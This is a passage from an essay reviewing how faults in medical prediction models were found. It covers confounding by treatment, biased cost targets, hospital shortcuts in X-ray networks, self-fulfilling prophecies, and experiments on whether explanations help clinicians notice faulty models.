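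Caruana and colleagues mention three ways to repair a network that underestimates the risk to asthma patients, and each has a drawback. Developers could retrain it without any asthma patients, but it would have no data on them. They could delete the asthma feature, although the network might learn part of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing. Or they could relabel every asthma patient in the training data as having died, which would treat receiving intensive care as equivalent to dying.

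A hospital could also keep the network as it is and add a separate rule to admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the network's score. That would protect those patients without changing the predictions for anyone else. A readable model used only for inspection would therefore have been enough to address the fault the researchers knew about.

They rejected the networks because of the faults they didn't know about, and inspecting a readable model helps less with those. A readable model can reveal a pattern only if it has learned it. Suppose that hospitals give especially aggressive care to patients who arrive with low blood pressure, confusion and a high fever together. A network could learn that this combination is safe. A GA2M has no term for three features together, so its graphs wouldn't show the problem. If the network is more accurate, it has probably learned something that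 the GA2M has not, and the hospital can't tell whether that is a medical insight or another effect of treatment.

The hospital is therefore likely to learn most about the network by inspecting the readable model when the two are about equally accurate. That is also when it loses least by using the readable model instead. This seems to have been the case for the larger pneumonia dataset once the GA2M was available. The choice was harder in the 1990s, because the readable models of the time were somewhat less accurate and the rule learner's output was not always easy to read. Its rule sets in the 1997 study averaged 204 rules.

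Size is a problem for additive models too. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms and matched the best unreadable model they tried, with an AUC of 0.78. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, overall or for each patient, so that doctors see the most influential ones first. A misleading term with a small effect, or one that matters only for a rare condition, could be thousands of places down the list, where a doctor is unlikely to look.

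## Other medical decisions that are partly right or right only in some settings

The pneumonia model was right about asthma patients who received the usual care, but its predictions were the wrong basis for deciding whom to send home. Other medical models are right in similarly limited ways. Some accurately predict something other than what the hospital needs to know. Others work only at the hospitals that supplied their training data, or only while doctors keep treating patients as they do now, and some reach correct answers for bad reasons. Explanations helped people find some of these faults, but people found several others without them.

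### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined widely used commercial software at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of its risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

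The program's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The scores missed these differences because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination reduce the care that Black patients receive. A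 program that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill they are, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, to see how much the target mattered. The table shows the share of each outcome that the top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
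| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions lowers performance on the old objective by 4.4 percentage points and raises it on the new one by 4.3. The choice between the two cholesterol drugs involves the same kind of trade-off. The number of chronic conditions is still only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, because the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most.

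The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and costs. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the old target, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

The researchers found the fault by comparing scores with later health records, separately for each race. To work out the cause, they needed to know the training target, but not how the program turned a patient's insurance claims into a score. This counts against a strong form of the case for explanations. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, warn that biases in an unreadable model can remain undetected until they cause errors. Race would not appear in a readable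 version of this program. A doctor reading it would probably have seen that more diagnoses and higher past costs raise the score, and neither would look wrong.

A defender could point out that the audit came only after the program was in wide use, depended on unusual access to data, and found a bias against a group the researchers had decided to check. But a hospital with several years of records could make the same comparison before adopting such a program.

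Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. The doctors received background information from patients' records but weren't told how the scores were produced, so these figures don't show whether an explanation would have helped them.

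### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

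The first figure was misleading even for the two original hospitals. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, both much lower than its score on the combined set. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against only 1.2% of the NIH ones. If the test images had the same rates, about 73% of the pairs that make up the combined AUC compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get all those pairs right without examining the lungs. With half credit for the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a ranking and measured 0.861.

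Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, because it predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. To check whether X-rays reveal where they come from, the team trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Because these heatmaps explain only the second network, they show that the shortcut was available to the pneumonia network but not whether that network used it.

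An experiment provided better evidence. The team put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
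| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Going from the first row to the balanced set lowered AUC by 0.16 at the original hospitals and raised it by 0.09 in Indiana. Most of the lost 0.16 had presumably come from recognising the hospital. The gain is uncertain, since the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and each AUC there has a margin of error of about 0.09.

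Using a model only where its developers trained it doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the images only after inspecting them by hand.

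### How explanations identified the COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection built largely from figures in scientific publications, and their negative images all came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, perfectly separated positive from negative images.

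The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. The researchers considered other reasons for the drop, but neither using simpler models nor defining a positive case more strictly improved results on the outside images. A second set of networks, trained on the Spanish images, also did badly on images from elsewhere, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

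DeGrave and colleagues then used explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. Saliency maps, a type of heatmap, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The team also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to alter an image until a second network can't distinguish it from images of another kind. To make a negative X-ray look positive, the generative networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also often changed the markers and borders.

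Both methods only suggested what the networks were using, so the team tested this directly. They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image, where it tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds.

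The explanations indicated which feature was at fault, which the fall in accuracy on Spanish images could not do. But the test on those images had already shown that the networks were unreliable. Anyone who knew that all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another could also have predicted trouble before training began.

DeGrave and colleagues make a stronger claim for explanations when a shortcut works in several hospitals. Their networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray in both collections. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network can gain accuracy by recognising men, and doing so will also improve its results in a test at the second hospital. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so many of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs also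 show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well in many hospitals but fail in an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated yet. A heatmap that highlighted the tube would warn a radiologist. Testing the network on untreated patients would also reveal the fault, if someone thought to do it.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each try to separate positive from negative images by one suspicious property. The paper reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. These programs can find only the types of shortcut their designers had in mind, whereas a heatmap may reveal one that nobody expected.

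A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable X-ray models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. That makes sense for a shortcut like the one in the COVID-19 images, because ten times as many images from the same two sources would have the same fault.

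### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Confounding by treatment, which caused the asthma problem, can also arise when treatment starts at a fixed measurement. In the invented example below, a patient's risk of dying rises with their blood sodium level, and treatment lowers that risk to 8%. The hospital treats everyone with a level of 150 or more.

| Sodium (mEq/L) | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Risk in the hospital's records |
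| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 144 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 147 | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| 149 | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| 151 | 15% | 8% | 8% |

A model trained on these records will correctly learn that patients at 151 die less often than patients at 149. If the hospital used the model to decide who needs attention, it would neglect the patients at 151. Doctors who asked why the risk falls at 150 might discover that they should start treatment at a lower level.

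In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched for such patterns in real records. They fitted additive models, which they report were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees, and tested each curve for jumps and for places where the risk changed direction. In a 1989 pneumonia database, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The familiar paradox also appeared, as asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds.

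MIMIC is a database of intensive care patients at one hospital that covers three decades. In all three versions examined, the risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145, then fell at 150. Patients with sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. In the newest version, which also records treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about the level where the risk fell.

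Creatinine, which is high when the kidneys work poorly, showed a similar pattern. The risk peaked at 3.5 mg/dL, a round-number threshold in two standard intensive care scores, and then declined. Above that level, more patients received continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that some patients with lower levels might also benefit from it.

As with asthma, people found this problem by reading the model, but the curves alone don't show that earlier treatment would help. Patients just below and just above 150 are probably much alike, so a sudden drop there is good evidence that treatment works near that level. A slow decline over a wide range is weaker evidence because the patients may differ in other ways. Those with very high creatinine, for instance, may include many with long-standing kidney disease whose doctors already know them well.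 Treatment can also do harm if it starts too early. The remedy would be to change the treatment threshold, and the hospital could not tell from a change in the model's score whether that had helped.

### Accurate predictions that make themselves come true

In the cases so far, the harm came from a difference between the records and the decision. A model can also change the outcomes on which the hospital later tests it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with late-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients most likely to live another six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

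In one example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because these patients usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, and the patients who lose the treatment in this example are the only ones it was helping.

The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
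| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises by 0.10. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The argument goes as follows:

1. Patients fall into two groups, and the model gives one of them a higher predicted chance of the outcome.
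2. Before the model arrived, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Now it treats only the group with the higher prediction, so treatment changes for exactly one group.
3. If that change widens the difference between the groups' outcomes in the direction the model predicted, the AUC rises. If it narrows the difference, the AUC falls.
4. Whether the change harms patients depends on something else, namely whether the treatment was good for the group that gained or lost it.

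The AUC can therefore rise when patients are harmed and fall when they benefit. Suppose a different hospital has 100 untreated patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. It starts giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of its declining accuracy, it would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

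To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital has to know what it did before and what kind of outcome the model predicts.

| The model predicts | Who now gets treatment | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Nobody treated | harm | benefit |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Everyone treated | benefit | harm |
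| A good outcome | Patients with the best prospects | Nobody treated | benefit | harm |
| A good outcome | Patients with the best prospects | Everyone treated | harm | benefit |

The table applies only if the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else changes their outcomes. Real models use many features, and hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, so the proof doesn't establish how common the problem is. In simulations that met the assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUCs rose even when the treatment effects were not extreme. They also point to a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

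Calibration is a better warning sign for the hospital than the AUC. A model is calibrated if, for example, half the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated when everyone received treatment. Once the model was in use, it still predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in this setting can stay perfectly calibrated only if using it made no difference to patients, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because it changed treatment only where the treatment had no effect.

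Poor calibration shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have improved. Updating a model whose predictions no longer fit is commonly recommended, but it can be the wrong response. If the hospital retrains this model on the new records, it will accurately predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital will keep withholding the treatment that would have raised survival to 50%.

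An explanation would do little to reveal this fault. The radiotherapy model has a single feature, so anyone can read it, and it correctly shows that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a cancer specialist would expect this pattern. She could still foresee the harm if she knew which tumours respond to radiotherapy and asked what the hospital planned to do with the predictions. Like Cooper and colleagues in the pneumonia project, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns doctors to use the model or not. They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict.

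### Correct answers with faulty reasons or incomplete plans

A test that scores only the final answer gives a model full marks for a correct answer, however the model reached it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* that GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, could choose the correct diagnosis for a medical image and still give a faulty rationale. GPT-4V is now an old model, so the study illustrates a type of fault but can't show how often current models have it.

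Other tests of GPT-4V suggest how a model can get an image question right without understanding the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that GPT-4V correctly answered 76 of 98 clinical questions from the text alone, and that adding the images did not improve its accuracy. The patient's history was often enough to identify the answer, so a correct answer was poor evidence that the model could read the images. The researchers found this by removing the images, without analysing any rationale.

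*Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites similar results, including an earlier study in which GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% when the researchers added context. In that study, the model often described findings that were not there. A doctor can catch an invented finding only if she sees the model's rationale and can compare it with the scan, though a written rationale doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

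A correct diagnosis can also come with a poor plan. A model might correctly diagnose a bacterial infection but recommend penicillin to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 diagnoses right but proposes a safe and complete plan for only 60 of the patients, while model B gets 80 diagnoses right and proposes such a plan for 72. A hospital would choose A if it compared diagnoses but B if it compared plans. To see the difference, it needs doctors to grade the plans separately, but it doesn't need an explanation of either model.

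### What exposed each fault

The table below can't show how often explanations find faults that other methods miss, because researchers who develop explanation methods look for cases where those methods work, and faults that no method has found don't appear in the literature. It does show that people often needed several kinds of evidence, and that the most useful fact was sometimes what the developers had trained the model to predict or where the data came from.

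| What exposed the fault | Case | In what sense the model was right | Effect of a repair on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of health outcomes by race, with the training target known | Care programme, Obermeyer and colleagues | It predicted costs about equally well for both groups | Share of costs captured fell from 16.5% to 12.1%; share of chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8% |
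| Test at a third hospital, then an experiment with pneumonia rates | Pneumonia X-rays, Zech and colleagues | It ranked patients well across the two original hospitals | In the experiment, AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.739 at the original hospitals and rose from 0.641 to 0.732 in Indiana, with wide margins |
| Test on outside images, then explanations, then marker swaps | COVID-19 X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues | It separated images from the original sources | Simpler models and stricter labels did not help on outside images |
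| Readable curves, then treatment records | Risk at treatment thresholds, Lengerich and colleagues | It predicted deaths under current treatment | The remedy is a different treatment threshold |
| Mathematical argument; in practice, a randomised trial | Hypothetical radiotherapy model, van Amsterdam and colleagues | It ranked patients by survival before and after the hospital adopted it | AUC may fall when decisions improve |
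| Removing the images | Exam questions, *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* | It chose most of the correct answers from the text | No repair |
| Reading the rationales | Image diagnoses, Jin and colleagues | It chose the correct diagnosis | No repair |

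## Whether explanations help people notice the fault

The researchers who found the faults described in the previous section were mostly looking for them, and they had ample time and data. The case for requiring explanations depends on a reviewer or doctor recognising from an explanation, in the course of ordinary work, that something is wrong. Experimenters have tested this by giving people faulty models, with and without explanations. Explanations have generally helped people work with good models more than they have helped them notice bad ones.

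### Reviewing a model before anyone uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image models. In one dataset they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to judge bone age from the tag. Their other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to new images. They called the model faulty if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class paired with the shortcut, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

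They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told a random group of participants about possible shortcuts and did not tell the others. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, scores for how much the model relied on concepts that a person had named in advance, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median answers.

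| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who didn't know about possible shortcuts never clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only concept scores brought the median rating of the faulty model below the middle of the scale. The results are slightly more favorable to explanations than the paper's title suggests, because heatmaps and concept scores lowered the uninformed group's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering its rating of the sound one. But a hospital whose reviewers all answered 3 might well still use the model.

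Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave a sound model X-rays with the tag on them, the heatmaps tended to highlight the tag even though the model ignored it. A reviewer who trusted those heatmaps could have rejected a sound model.

### Suspected and unsuspected faults

A reviewer who suspects the tag can collect X-rays that carry it, ask for explanations of the class it is supposed to signal, and check whether the heatmaps highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure. Without that suspicion, a reviewer will probably look at ordinary images, and a heatmap can highlight the tag only on an X-ray that has one. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag and she looks at 20 heatmaps chosen at random, the chance that none of those X-rays has it is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Even if one does, she still has to realise that the bright patch in the corner matters.

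Even when the researchers tested specifically for the blurred background, neither the heatmaps nor the concept scores reliably revealed it. Concept scores are also limited to concepts that somebody has thought of.

Post hoc explanations therefore have a fairly small role. A reviewer who already suspects the tag can test her suspicion without a heatmap, by pasting the tag onto some X-rays and checking whether the predictions change. The researchers originally confirmed the fault this way.

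*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones. If they differ, the explanations contain some information about the fault. But a hospital usually has only one model, with no sound version to compare it to.

Readable models of patient records have an advantage here, because a doctor who goes through every curve of an additive model will see the one for asthma whether or not she suspects a problem with it. Heatmaps explain one image at a time, so they don't give her a full list of features to check. Adebayo and colleagues tested only post hoc explanations of image models, so their results aren't evidence against reading a scoring table or a set of risk curves before the model is used.

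### A readable model and a three-bathroom apartment

Studying a model at leisure is different from seeing it while making a decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. For ordinary apartments, everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

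The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high, and measured how far people's estimates departed from the model's price.

| Experiment | People | Design | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse if people saw the weights |
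| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse if people saw the weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow their model more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following it would have improved their estimates.

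Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. The last two experiments fit that account, because the disadvantage disappeared when people had already studied the apartment themselves or when a message drew their attention to it. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

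The readable weights hindered participants who were pricing apartments, but they helped the researchers look for weaknesses in the model. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weight for bathrooms and asking what would mislead the model, and they write that this would have been harder with a black box. This suggests it is better to have experts read a model before a hospital adopts it than to show its workings to every doctor for every patient. However, the participants were lay people who were paid the same whatever they answered, and doctors may behave differently.

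### Clinicians with a good model and a biased one

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a closer test in the medical journal JAMA. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were image-based, and some of the models were systematically biased.

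The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. The changes in the table come from Healthcare Dive.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Correct diagnoses per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 73 |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 77 |
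| Biased model | −11.3 | 62 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 | 64 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the study's conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models." Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

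If we take the small differences at face value, explanations would still be worth having in a hospital that doesn't know how often its model is biased. Let p be the share of patients for whom the model behaves like the biased one. Without explanations, the model does more good than harm if 2.9(1 − p) > 11.3p, which holds when p is below about 20%. With explanations, the condition is 4.4(1 − p) > 9.0p, which holds when p is below about 33%. This wider margin of safety doesn't depend on anyone noticing the bias.

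*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from a model, and one group also saw heatmaps. This group's precision, the share of reported lesions that were real, was 6.4 percentage points higher. They followed the model's correct predictions 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for radiologists without heatmaps, and they didn't work more slowly.

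An explanation can lead people to follow correct advice more often without helping them notice faults. Suppose a heatmap only makes radiologists more trusting, so that they accept an extra 10% of a model's yes/no answers, right or wrong, that they would otherwise have reversed. If the model is right about 90 of 100 X-rays, they accept 9 more right answers and 1 more wrong one, a net gain of 8. If the model is right about only 30, they accept 3 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, a net loss of 4. An experiment with the more accurate model would make the heatmap look very useful.

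Greater trust can't fully account for this, because Senoner and colleagues also found that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. The type of task may also matter. A radiologist who sees a highlighted spot can check whether it is a lesion. But a highlighted area of cloudy lung could be a sign of pneumonia or heart failure, so the highlight doesn't show a clinician whether the model's diagnosis is right.

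Barnett and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2024 that clinicians classified electrical recordings of the brain (EEGs) more accurately with help from an interpretable model, whose reasoning they could follow, than with no help. This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from being able to follow the reasoning.

### The dispute over post hoc explanations in medicine

Before these trials, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not require explanations before approving medical software. They say a post hoc rationale may have nothing to do with the real reasons for a prediction, leaving the doctor with what they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a simple explanation can make a doctor overconfident.

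They would prefer clinical trials of how well software performs when its intended users operate it, and London (2019) takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. They also suggest letting doctors change the inputs and see how the model's output changes.

Babic and colleagues accept explanations or readable models in two cases. Researchers may use post hoc explanations to generate hypotheses that they then test, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. And if software decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine, Babic and colleagues want an interpretable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, because patients are owed a fair procedure. A hospital with more patients than beds seems to fall under the second case.

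Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, concede to these critics that explanation methods have produced reassuring accounts of untrained models and may fail to detect shortcuts. But they argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations often don't describe how they reached their judgements either, and colleagues still rely on those explanations.

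Their main evidence is the lung-lesion study, in which heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. They also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output. They argue that a doctor who can do that is better able to decide how much weight to give the model and to explain her decision to a patient.

To reduce the risk of overreliance, they recommend making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before seeing the model's output. The apartment experiments give this some support, since seeing the weights did no harm when people had made their own estimates first.

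Hatherley and colleagues make a good case that explanations can improve the joint accuracy of a doctor and a model that is usually right. Babic and colleagues have the stronger case on systematic faults, where the JAMA trial found that explanations brought little benefit. Hatherley and colleagues also ask why post hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones, which are often biased and overconfident too. One answer is that a doctor's misleading explanation affects her own patients, whereas a model may repeat the same one in every hospital that uses it.

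Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, share many of the doubts about post hoc explanations but defend interpretable models. They argue that a less accurate interpretable model may sometimes lead to better outcomes for patients. Accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on the predictions. Experts who have seen an algorithm make even minor mistakes tend to reject its advice, especially if they find the algorithm opaque.

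An invented example shows how much accuracy such a preference could outweigh. Suppose doctors are right about 80 patients in 100 on their own, about 90 if they always follow a black box, and about 87 if they always follow an interpretable model. If they always follow the interpretable model but follow the black box only half the time, they get 87 patients right with the interpretable model and 85 with the black box. The black box is better only if they follow it for more than 70% of patients.

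It is uncertain whether doctors behave this way. In the apartment experiments, people didn't follow a readable model more than an unreadable one. But they couldn't choose which model they got, so the experiments don't show which one they would have agreed to use. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also mention pathologists who want software only to point out suspicious areas, and who care less about its accuracy because they will examine those areas themselves. Their paper has no trial, however, in which a less accurate, interpretable model led to better results than a more accurate one.

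### Explanations aimed at a known conflict of interest

In the experiments so far, someone had to look at an explanation and notice a problem. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, instead consider a regulator who uses explanations to measure a model. In their economic model, an agent, such as a lender or a software vendor, builds a prediction model and wants it to be as accurate as possible. A principal, such as a regulator or a hospital, wants something slightly different but can't examine a complex model in full. The principal sees only a simple summary of the model, made up of the effects of a few chosen features.

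The principal can limit the agent to simple models that she can read completely, or she can allow any model and set conditions on the summary. In the second case, the agent complies with the conditions and does as he likes with everything the summary leaves out.

The example below applies this to pneumonia, with invented risks of death in percent. The vendor predicts the risk under usual care, while the hospital wants to know the risk if a patient isn't given a bed. These risks differ only for patients with asthma. The four groups of patients are equally common, and the hospital can check the effect of only one feature.

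| | Under 80, no asthma | 80 or over, no asthma | Under 80, asthma | 80 or over, asthma | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk the hospital wants to know | 4 | 16 | 10 | 18 | |
| Vendor's model, no conditions | 4 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Simple model that uses only age | 7 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 5 |
| Complex model, hospital checks the effect of age | 8 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Complex model, hospital checks the effect of asthma | 4 | 16 | 10 | 18 | 0 |

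Age has the largest effect in the vendor's model, so a general-purpose explanation would report on age. If the hospital checks age, it can require the right average for each age group (7% and 17%), but the vendor will still rate asthma patients as safer than other patients within each group. If the hospital checks asthma, it can require the right averages for patients with and without asthma (14% and 10%), and the vendor can use its knowledge of age to rate patients correctly within each group.

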